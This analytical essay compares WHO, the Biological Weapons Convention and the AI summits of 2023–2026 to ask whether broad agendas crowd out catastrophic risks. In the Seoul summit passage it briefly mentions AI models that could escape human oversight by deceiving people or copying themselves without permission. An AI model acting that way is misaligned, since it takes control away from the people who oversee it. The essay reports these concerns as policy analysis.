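Before 2005 the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on reporting outbreaks, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments often failed to report even those. WHO could act only on reports from the affected country. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, found only one case, cholera in Guinea in 1970, in which WHO published news of a reportable outbreak that the government had not reported.

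The World Health Assembly asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995. That year the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which had also attempted biological attacks, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Fidler argues that fear of bioterrorism gave the revision powerful new supporters among security officials, because doctors and health laboratories would be the first to deal with an attack. The revision still moved slowly until the SARS epidemic of 2003.

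*Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (Whelan 2008) is an account by Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the final negotiations. A central problem was how to include outbreaks that did not arise naturally, which raised the issues of deliberate attacks and gaps in arms control treaties, especially the BWC. Whelan's compromise draft of January 2005 had few passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, but one covered sharing information after a suspected intentional release.

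In December 2004 a United Nations panel had made the problem harder by suggesting that the Security Council could send experts to investigate a suspicious outbreak and order governments to comply. Whelan was trying to get more than 190 countries to accept the rules voluntarily, so the organisers contacted officials in New York to explain how sensitive the talks were.

Outbreaks with unnatural causes were still among the last open issues when the final session began on 12 May 2005. Negotiators finished early on 14 May. The final text defines disease as an illness that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", and uses the same phrase in the duty to inform WHO of unexpected or unusual events. It does not mention deliberate release. The Assembly adopted the Regulations on 23 May.

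In its publication *International Health Regulations (2005)*, PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, interprets the phrase as covering natural, accidental and deliberate releases. The United States recorded the same understanding when it accepted the Regulations, and Iran objected to the American conditions. In 2002, though, the Assembly had put "deliberate use" in the title of a resolution on biological and chemical agents. Governments may have been more careful in 2005 because the Regulations, unlike the resolution, would bind them. The anthrax letters were also a fresher memory in 2002.

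The neutral wording is useful because a health ministry often cannot tell where a disease came from in the first days of an outbreak. Under the Regulations, it can report the outbreak without accusing another country or admitting to an accident. A rule that applied only to suspected attacks would have given governments a reason not to treat an outbreak as one.

But the duty to report applies only after something has gone wrong. The 2005 text set no standard for guarding laboratories, and WHO cannot inspect one without the government's permission. WHO's general wording covered laboratory accidents, but in June 2025 a WHO scientific advisory group reported that it could neither investigate nor rule out such an accident as the source of COVID-19, because China had not supplied the information it needed.

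### Laboratories on a crowded agenda

The 2005 Assembly also adopted a resolution on laboratory biosafety. The Assembly did not adopt a similarly broad one on laboratory risks until May 2024, although the number of laboratories built for the most dangerous organisms had grown in the meantime. The second resolution advanced despite a crowded agenda, which is evidence against crowding out even though the 19-year gap looks like it. The Executive Board recommended the resolution in January 2024, at a session that also recommended resolutions on organ transplants and sport events.

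The Board's text, in WHO's *Extracts from document EB154/2024/REC/1* (2024), covers accidents, theft and misuse. It asks countries to adopt national strategies for laboratories that handle organisms with "potentially catastrophic consequences" if released. It also asks them to train staff, regulate who may possess or transfer such organisms, and share information about accidents. The Director-General is to help countries that request it, and to arrange talks on common standards for assessing laboratories and reporting incidents.

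All of this is voluntary. The resolution addresses countries "in accordance with national context and priorities", and it calls for national strategies only "within the capacities and priorities of each sovereign Member State". It sets no deadline for countries to pass a law and names no one to check whether they do. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations, whose members work on laboratory safety, summarised it as treating managing these risks as a necessary part of health security. That raises the status of the issue, but governments could support the resolution while committing to almost nothing.

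The resolution has had some effect on WHO's own work. WHO updated its laboratory biosecurity guidance in 2024 to cover genetic modification, artificial intelligence and the protection of laboratories in wartime, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance*. In September 2025, WHO's committee for the Eastern Mediterranean considered a regional follow-up, *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025).

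The resolution also requires progress reports in 2026, 2028 and 2030, which keep the subject on the agenda but may not lead to much discussion. WHO's progress reports for the 2025 Assembly covered the 2005 resolution on laboratories in about two pages, between patient safety and the remaining stocks of smallpox virus.

The Pandemic Agreement would go further by making pandemic prevention, including laboratory safety, a binding duty, though a heavily qualified one. That duty cannot take effect until governments settle a separate dispute over vaccines and pathogen samples.

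### Why some states distrusted "health security"

Supporters of biosecurity usually describe it as part of "health security", a term that many governments accepted only with reservations. In *Can Foreign Policy Make a Difference to Health?*, Møgedal, of the Norwegian foreign ministry, and Alveberg (2010) noted that countries had not agreed on a definition of the term, and warned that trust between nations suffers when some can protect their citizens in a pandemic and others cannot. They described an initiative by the foreign ministers of Brazil, France, Indonesia, Norway, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand, who preferred to speak of shared risk and responsibility rather than of each country protecting its own borders.

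Whelan recalled that developing countries also objected to duties they could not afford, while the Regulations would not specify how much help they would receive. Governments had until 2012 to build eight basic capacities, such as disease surveillance and laboratories. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* (Olu, 2016) reports that fewer than 20 per cent had done so by then, and only about a third by 2014.

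The Third World Network made the charge more bluntly during the talks that followed COVID-19. One article in its collection *The Road to IHR Reform* is headed with the claim that emergency preparedness initiatives "serve the interest of developed countries", and another accuses the United States of pushing "onerous" obligations on developing countries.

The claim that broad agendas crowd out catastrophic risks is weakest for ordinary disease surveillance. The Ebola epidemic killed 11,315 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Olu thinks stronger basic capacities there could have reduced the damage. Those three countries had more to gain from early detection than any rich country did.

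Biosecurity is a harder case. Suppose a health minister has a million dollars to spend on either measles vaccination or better security at the national laboratory. Vaccination would save children in the minister's own country this year. Better security would probably make no visible difference, and if it prevented a disaster, most of the people saved might live abroad. Choosing vaccination would be reasonable, so foreign donors would probably have to pay for the security. A broad forum cannot solve this funding problem by putting laboratories higher on its agenda.

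### How countries score on biosecurity

For years governments graded themselves on the capacities that the Regulations required. In 2014 Sierra Leone reported scores above 70 per cent on five of the eight. Ebola then exposed large gaps in its surveillance, laboratories, public communication and health workforce.

In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts and national officials together grade a country's capacity in 19 areas, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). Wright, Fagan and colleagues (2020), in *Health Emergency and Disaster Risk Management*, describe it as voluntary. One of the areas is biosafety and biosecurity. Along with antimicrobial resistance, it has repeatedly been among the weakest areas in reviews of the published results, and many poorer countries scored only 1 or 2 for it. Immunisation has been among the strongest.

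The Global Health Security Index covers 195 countries, including those that have not invited evaluators. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Its first edition, in 2019, gave these average scores out of 100.

| Subject | Average score, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Immunisation | 85.0 |
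| Antimicrobial resistance | 42.4 |
| Diseases that spread from animals | 27.1 |
| Biosafety | 22.8 |
| Emergency planning | 16.9 |
| Biosecurity | 16.0 |
| Oversight of research that others could misuse | 1.7 |
| All subjects | 40.2 |

The second edition, in 2021, found that 94 per cent of countries had no national oversight of research that others could misuse.

The Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, and both then had many deaths from COVID-19. Critics concluded that the Index measured the wrong things or left out important ones, such as political leadership and public trust. Later studies disagreed about whether countries with high scores had fewer deaths, partly because countries differ in age structure and in how well they count deaths. The pandemic did not test the biosecurity scores, because it did not show which countries could have prevented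 the theft of a pathogen.

Other criticisms bear more directly on biosecurity. The Index relies on public information, so a country that keeps its security arrangements secret can score as badly as one that has none. Critics also thought the choice of subjects reflected the priorities of rich countries. The averages count every country equally, whatever laboratories it has. If the 15 countries with the most dangerous laboratories scored 80 and the other 180 scored 10, the average would be about 15, close to the actual figure, even though the danger would be fairly well controlled where it was greatest. Low scores elsewhere still matter, however, because laboratories there keep samples from outbreaks.

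The scores are only indirect evidence about agendas, because they measure what governments do at home. WHO discusses health emergencies every year, far more often than biosecurity, yet countries scored almost as badly on planning for them as on biosecurity. Regular discussion in Geneva had not been enough to get governments to prepare. Immunisation, by contrast, has had decades of donor money and a benefit that parents can see.

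### A smaller voluntary group

In February 2014 the United States and a group of other governments set up the Global Health Security Agenda because so few countries had carried out the Regulations. Olu reports that it brought together 48 countries and several UN agencies. Wright and colleagues call it a non-binding coalition. Any interested country could join, and its work covered infectious disease threats but not the rest of WHO's agenda.

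Members divided the work into 11 "action packages", one of them on biosafety and biosecurity. Its target was for each country to have a national system that kept its most dangerous organisms in as few places as possible, with proper security, monitoring and training. WHO's eight basic capacities had included laboratories but no separate heading for biosecurity.

The group then tested a method for assessing countries in five of them: Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda and the United Kingdom. Two years later, WHO drew on that method for the Joint External Evaluation, and biosecurity became one of the evaluation's 19 areas. This is the best evidence for a two-track design, because a smaller group drew up a standard on a neglected subject and a nearly universal body then used it to grade countries that had never joined the group.

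The United States also promised more than a billion dollars to help 17 countries, but the money covered all the packages, so it did not have to go to biosecurity. Olu credits the group with helping to end the Ebola epidemic and calls the five trial assessments promising. But those assessments mainly recorded what countries could already do, so they are weak evidence that the group had improved anything. Olu, who worked for WHO, still thinks binding rules are a better long-term basis than voluntary groups.

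The smaller group did not protect biosecurity from competition either. Its later goal was for more than 100 countries to reach "demonstrated capacity", a score of 4, in at least five technical areas by 2024. A government could meet that goal through immunisation, surveillance, laboratories, reporting and staff training, which all help with ordinary outbreaks, while still scoring 1 on biosecurity. The group also depended heavily on American leadership and money, and the United States cut its health aid sharply in 2025.

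### A treaty with one subject

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a narrow agenda. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, and nearly 190 countries have joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention has four permanent officials in Geneva and a budget of roughly two million dollars a year. WHO has several thousand staff and spends about a thousand times as much, though only a small part of that goes to laboratory security. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify that members comply, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

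The ban itself has probably done some good. Many experts had feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, credits the ban with a large part in preventing this. But in the early 1990s the world learned of secret programmes in Iraq and the former Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union had been one of the countries responsible for the treaty.

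Those revelations led members to negotiate a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that visits could expose company secrets and defence work. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

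The protocol was a package deal, even though the convention has only one subject. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so countries that export laboratory equipment control who can buy it. Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries see refused exports as a breach of that promise. The negotiators' mandate covered both verification and cooperation under Article X, so poorer members could ask for technology in return for accepting inspections, much as they later asked for vaccines in return for prevention measures.

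The United States also wanted to protect export controls, but its main objections were to inspection itself, so it might have rejected even a protocol limited to verification. Linkage complicated the talks but probably did not end them.

Members can still make accusations under the convention, but with little result. In 2022 Russia complained about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. A meeting of members reached no consensus, as a later UN General Assembly resolution recorded. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate, and only China voted with it. The convention had no inspectors whom both sides trusted, so its members could neither confirm the accusation nor clear the accused countries.

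### Sixty days of talks

At a conference in 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, ending what the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, called "a 21-year-old deadlock". The group has seven topics, including verification, scientific advice, cooperation under Article X and help for a member that suffers an attack. Members encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), but it needed another year.

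Its schedule allowed 60 working days for substantive work. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six hours of meetings a day for the final session, and at that rate the whole process comes to about 360 hours. WHO's committee on health emergencies had about 42 hours in its first four meetings. The narrow forum gave delegates more time, but these figures don't show whether they used it to agree on firm commitments.

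CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Guthrie, describes what delegations worked on in August 2026. On the first day, they reopened several paragraphs that they had already accepted in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody". The next day they discussed whether "biannually" in an earlier text meant twice a year or every two years.

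Much of the bargaining was about Article X. Members plan to create one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation, and they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. India pointed out that every member was originally going to pay into the cooperation fund, but that contributions had become voluntary in the search for consensus. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors outside the convention, while the Netherlands said it would be unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

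Export controls were probably the hardest subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described them as deeply contested, with some states stressing access to materials and expertise and others stressing their right to refuse a transfer. The draft would set up another working group on verification, but delegates disagreed about whether any arrangements it discussed could be legally binding. So even if they agree on the whole text, they will still be discussing verification 25 years after the protocol collapsed.

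Small delegations struggled here too. The chair divided the remaining disputes into seven clusters, and members discussed five of them in parallel closed groups. Some delegations had only one person available for most of the time and told Guthrie privately that they could not follow everything. Donors had paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. A single-subject treaty can have as many simultaneous meetings as a health assembly if its subject has enough parts.

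By the end of the August session, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure may be misleading, because the rest included the most difficult questions, such as when decisions should require consensus. The Doha trade talks collapsed when most topics were nearly settled. As in the pandemic talks, the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until members accept the whole document. Most delegations broadly supported the draft. Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions, though in August the United States also opposed several passages that others accepted.

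Bencini warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement. The final session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days to settle the remaining issues. The group must report to a conference of all members in 2027.

### How much of the difference comes from breadth

Neither forum has secured strong measures against an engineered, stolen or accidentally released pathogen. The main differences are these.

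| | WHO | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Outbreaks of any origin, and laboratory safety and security | Weapons, and help to make them |
| Binding duties | Report unusual outbreaks | Never make or transfer the weapons; ban them at home |
| Laboratory standards | Detailed guidance, which countries may ignore | No common standard |
| Inspection without consent | No | No |
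| Regular checks | Annual self-reports and voluntary outside evaluations | Annual declarations, which only about half of members submit |

This comparison counts against the simple claim that broad agendas crowd out catastrophic risks. The weapons treaty has a single subject and far more time for it, but still has no inspectors or permanent scientific body. WHO, with its broad agenda, produced laboratory guidance, a reporting duty and a system of grades. This is only weak support for broad agendas, however, because most of what WHO produced on laboratories is voluntary, and its one binding duty was possible partly because negotiators removed the mention of deliberate release.

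The two forums also do different jobs. An accident at a peaceful vaccine laboratory does not breach the BWC, and WHO has no authority to decide that a government is making weapons. It is much harder to get governments to accept verification than better laboratory training, because verification lets foreigners into places that states want to keep secret. WHO might have failed just as badly if its members had asked it to inspect weapons sites. Other bodies also cover part of the danger. For example, since 2004 the Security Council has required every state to keep biological weapons and related materials out of terrorists' hands.

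The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, shows that a narrow treaty can be strong. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it deals with one kind of weapon and promises members peaceful cooperation. It has an organisation of about 500 people that inspects factories and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. Governments agreed on it just after the Cold War, with support from the chemical industry, and inspectors can count tonnes of a chemical more easily than they can judge the purpose of a small biological sample. Political timing, industry support and ease of inspection therefore explain at least as much of the difference between the two treaties as the length of their agendas does.

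One small episode suggests that politics strongly affects how each forum treats biosecurity. A footnote in the WHO's 2024 resolution refers to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and American universities helped to write. When delegates discussed the same guidelines at the BWC in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, Iran wanted weaker wording, and China said it could go no further than "acknowledge". The American government had changed by then, and rivals care more about a reference when it appears in a text on weapons. Two forums and a few texts are not enough to show how much each of these explains the difference.

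Some delegates are already quietly asking whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, who heard them in August, thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could demand technology in exchange for progress on investigations or scientific advice. But developing countries would have less reason to take part, and a ban on use would not cover how laboratories store their samples.

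## The AI summits from 2023 to 2026: a wider agenda or changed politics?

Each AI summit has covered more subjects than the one before it and ended with a published text, so readers can trace changes in the coverage of catastrophic risks almost line by line. The cause of these changes is harder to identify, because Britain and the United States both changed government between the second and third summits, and each summit had a different main host.

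The summit agenda had narrowed before it widened. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 suggested a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee was mainly concerned with bias, privacy and the power of big technology companies, and thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". By the time Britain held its summit in 2023, ChatGPT had appeared and the government was more worried about the most advanced systems.

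### Four summits and their texts

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France | India |
| Themes | Misuse of advanced AI, loss of control over it | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Skills, inclusion, trusted AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic growth and social good |
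| Attendance | About 100 people | Leaders online, then a ministers' meeting | More than 1,000 people | About 600,000, including the public |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU; leaders of 10 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund |
| Severe harm in the final text | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" from weapons and from systems that evade human oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
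| New commitments on severe harm | Government testing of new models, a scientific report | Company safety frameworks, proposals for risk thresholds, cooperation between safety institutes | None in the statement | None |
| Other commitments | Support for wider cooperation on AI | Shared aims on access and energy use | A public-interest AI platform, observatories on energy and jobs | Data on how people use AI, tests in more languages, shared tools |

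At Bletchley, a smaller group did the most practical work. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session on 2 November at which ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models before release. China had signed the main declaration the day before but was not in this group.

Six months later, in Seoul, the agenda already covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. But the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific about severe harm than the Bletchley declaration. It described models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Ministers planned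 to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

Sixteen companies also made promises in Seoul, listed in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and which ones it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise was voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, though they agreed to take advice from governments and others. It is still the strongest undertaking from any of the summits.

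The Paris summit produced nothing comparable. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada has a three-sentence paragraph on safety, which praises the two earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments that came from them, and promises further work on transparency and on "the risks of AI to information integrity". The new projects in the statement were a platform for public-interest AI and groups to study AI's effects on energy and employment. There was one further result from outside the French programme. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the summit to launch a system for AI developers to report on their own safety practices. The G7 countries had started that work in 2023.

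The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has one paragraph on each of its seven themes and another on the project attached to each theme. Under security, it calls for a better understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI and supports voluntary measures by industry. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed two separate commitments on usage data and on tests in more languages. Those four had also signed commitments in Seoul.

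Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported different reactions to the company commitments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that companies had made any. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

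### The evidence for crowding out

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to "AI safety" in the four main declarations, finding 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The "AI safety" label is a little misleading, because the Bletchley and Paris figures match the number of times "safe" or "safety" appears in any sense. The Paris statement uses the phrase "AI safety" only twice, both times in the sentence praising the earlier summits. Uses of the word "risk" fell even more sharply, from 18 at Bletchley to one in Paris and none in New Delhi.

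The thresholds are better evidence than word counts, which are a crude measure. Ministers in Seoul set an approximate deadline for agreeing on proposals for thresholds, but the statement from the next summit, in Paris, did not mention them. Of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul text, 21 also signed the Paris statement less than nine months later. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, published their safety frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, so the companies did more of what they had promised than the governments did.

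The decline is therefore real, and it came as the agenda grew. But Seoul doesn't fit a simple version of the crowding-out claim, because the summit had a clearly broader agenda than Bletchley and still produced more on severe harm. Six of the thirteen numbered paragraphs on the three themes in the ministers' statement were about safety, and the British co-hosts made sure it kept its own session. Adding two subjects did not visibly weaken the work on safety while the hosts still wanted results on it.

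People working on AI safety and on AI ethics both seem to have lost ground to business at the summits. Many people who care about social questions were not pleased with the New Delhi summit, which would be surprising if those questions had pushed out catastrophic risks. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, complained that the organisers had left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The only all-women panel took place in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo thought that "solidarity" and "societal impact" had never been central to any of the summits. They also described a growing programme of side events for people who work on AI ethics or AI safety.

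### Have the newcomers backed anything on severe risk?

The number of signatories rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, which is the best evidence that a broad agenda attracts states. The increase looks less impressive in Paris than in New Delhi. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 34 had not signed at Bletchley or in Seoul, but 21 of these were members of the EU, which had signed both earlier texts as a body. The other 13 were newcomers, including South Africa, Thailand and Norway. Six of the 28 Bletchley signatories did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States.

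Another 34 countries signed for the first time in New Delhi. They included Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Iran, Peru and Russia, and most were poorer countries that had not taken part in the series before. Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed earlier texts, were not among the signatories.

The argument for broad agendas is that the countries they attract will later support action on the catastrophic risk. Of the countries that joined the summits after Bletchley, only Mexico and New Zealand have done so in a summit text. Both signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which has passages on severe risks, and New Zealand also joined the Bletchley declaration in October 2024, according to the UK Government. When the two countries joined the summits, the agenda was only moderately broad and safety was still its first theme.

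The 68 countries that first signed in Paris or New Delhi have not backed a summit measure on severe risk, but neither summit offered them one. Some are EU members bound by European rules on the most capable models, but the EU adopted those rules in 2024, before the Paris summit. So the claim has hardly been tested. A host could test it by asking Ethiopia or Peru to support the Seoul thresholds.

China's record supports broad agendas less than it first appears to. China signed at Bletchley, and its ministers attended the Seoul meeting but did not join the agreement there, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. It signed again in Paris and in New Delhi. Supporters of broad agendas can point to its return in Paris, but China had already signed the text from Bletchley, the narrowest summit, which mentioned catastrophic harm. Only the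 Seoul text had provisions for ministers to promote outside evaluations of their own companies' models and to work on shared testing guidelines. China may prefer general texts to demanding ones, whatever their subject. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the company commitments in Seoul.

Kenya is the clearest case of a developing country taking up technical work on advanced AI. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. But Kenya was already at Bletchley, so the later broadening of the summits did not bring it in. The other members are eight richer countries and the EU, which all signed at Bletchley. No country that first signed in Paris or New Delhi has joined as a separate member.

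Researchers have been more active than governments. According to Transformer, the Global South Research Network on AI Safety, which its founders planned to launch in New Delhi, linked the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa with partners including Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio. The network may give some governments expert advice that they now lack, but as a group of research organisations it cannot commit a state to anything.

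### What else changed between the summits

The agenda, the hosts and the governments did not all change at the same pace, which helps to separate their effects.

| From one summit to the next | Agenda | Governments | New commitments on severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | Wider | Same in Britain and the United States | More |
| Seoul to Paris | Wider still | New in Britain (July 2024) and the United States (January 2025), new host | None in the statement |
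| Paris to New Delhi | Five themes to seven | Same in Britain and the United States, new host | None |

Commitments increased when the agenda widened under the same governments, then stopped when the host and two of the most important governments changed. Three steps between summits cannot prove much, and the last one is ambiguous. Between Paris and New Delhi, the agenda widened again and "safety" disappeared from the text while the American and British governments stayed the same, so a supporter of the crowding-out claim could fairly cite that step.

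France chose to emphasise access and shared benefits while Joe Biden was still president, so the change of government in Washington did not cause the French agenda. Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, had co-chaired a French AI commission that published its recommendations in March 2024, long before the American election. Belfield lists three of the commission's proposals for the summit: a fund of 500 million euros for public-interest AI, a scheme in which rich countries would pay for computing power in poorer ones, and a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards and check systems against them.

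The fate of those proposals suggests that politics mattered too. The public-interest platform survived, but the Paris statement mentions neither the payments for computing power nor the World AI Organisation. If the broad agenda had only crowded out safety, France's preferred subjects should have fared better. Instead, binding standards of every kind disappeared, as did most of the demanding provisions in the pandemic talks.

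The Paris statement was already weak on risk before Vice President JD Vance spoke at the summit. In *Leaked*, Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025, ten days after President Trump took office, that barely mentioned AI risks. The drafters might have been trying to suit the new American government, but the draft probably owed as much to France's earlier choices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast governments' priorities were changing, and saw the Paris summit as adapting to "post-election political realities". Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, pointed to new leaders in Brussels as well as Washington, and to other governments, including China's, that wanted AI mainly for economic growth.

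The United States refused the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration a year later, under the same president. The New Delhi text had more themes, so breadth alone cannot have been the objection. But it also uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention the United Nations, human rights or gender equality, all of which the Paris statement mentioned. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings took the American endorsement as a sign that the administration might still accept nonbinding cooperation.

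Britain's position is harder to explain. It declined to sign in Paris partly because the statement did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. Yet the New Delhi text, which Britain signed, has only a vague passage on security. Perhaps British ministers had changed their minds about what such statements were for, or did not want Britain to be one of the few rich countries not to sign.

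In New Delhi, the word "safe" may have been dropped from a heading in the declaration to win signatures. The relevant working group, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the heading became "Secure and Trusted AI". Before the summit, Transformer reported that the group would also produce a global governance framework, but the declaration recognises only a shared collection of tools and a voluntary guidance note. The subject had its own working group, so a lack of space on the agenda cannot explain the changes. No published account shows who asked for them, although they suited the United States, which had removed "safety" from the name of its institute the previous June.

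Hosts also wanted investment. CEPA's *AI Summitry* describes the Paris summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power, in which France announced 109 billion euros. In New Delhi, Indian ministers spoke of more than 200 billion dollars, much of it from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, whose plans ran for seven years or more. A host that wants companies to build data centres has a reason not to press them on limits to their models. The same motive leads hosts to invite more companies and add more commercial subjects, so the search for investment may partly explain the broad agenda.

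Rivalry between the great powers probably affected what states would sign more than the number of subjects on the agenda did. In his Paris speech, Vance warned other countries against working with China on AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged countries to build their own AI on American chips and models, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. These moves did not require a long agenda, and China had already declined to join the Seoul text under a different American president, at a summit where safety was the leading theme.

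### The work that moved elsewhere

The summits now do less on severe risks partly because other bodies took over work that the early summits had started. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in Seoul. Bengio presented the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), at the New Delhi summit, shortly after it came out. The report covers dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company agrees in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. It also covers work, human autonomy and the concentration of power, so its agenda is fairly broad too.

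In his foreword to that report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" and described the world's risk management as immature. His government's declaration, about two weeks later, did not use the word "safety", so it is an incomplete record of the host's views. Moving the work from summit declarations to scientific reports also has limits, because a minister can endorse a report without accepting any duty.

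The network of institutes also began in the early summits. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science, alongside the summit's declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The same ten countries had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. The network began work in November 2024, before the Paris summit and before Trump took office, so neither the broad agenda nor the new government could have prevented its launch.

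The network's later history helps separate politics from breadth, because the network has few members and one main subject. In December 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States had followed with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Safety" therefore disappeared from a narrow forum as well as a broad one, and a crowded agenda cannot explain its disappearance from the narrow one.

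The network still does relevant work under its new name. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, members completed their first shared guidance for outside organisations that test AI models, according to the British institute's report *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026). The guidance covers how to choose what to measure, how to keep results comparable between testers, and how to draw out a model's best performance, so that testers do not mistake a poorly prompted model for a weak one. The Canadian institute published advice on what evaluators should keep secret, such as test data on biological or chemical dangers. Members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

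According to Singh and colleagues, the institutes now test for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The Bletchley delegates worried about some of the same dangers, so less has been lost than the change of name suggests. But the tests do not oblige anyone to withhold a dangerous model. The Seoul thresholds were meant to do that, and no smaller forum has completed them.

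### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the UN held the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was open to every country, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists four subjects: the safe development of AI, help for developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and social and economic effects. Delegates still debated catastrophic harm, so a broad agenda and near-universal membership evidently don't prevent discussion of the most extreme dangers.

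But a debate requires almost nothing of its participants, and the governments and companies with the most control over advanced AI were reluctant to take part. The United States had opposed the Dialogue when the UN launched it in September 2025. The leaders of the main American AI companies also stayed away from the Geneva gathering. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes a trade hall there full of robotic dogs and networking equipment. China put its effort into its new Shanghai-based cooperation body, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes as a project on infrastructure and skills that runs alongside the UN talks.

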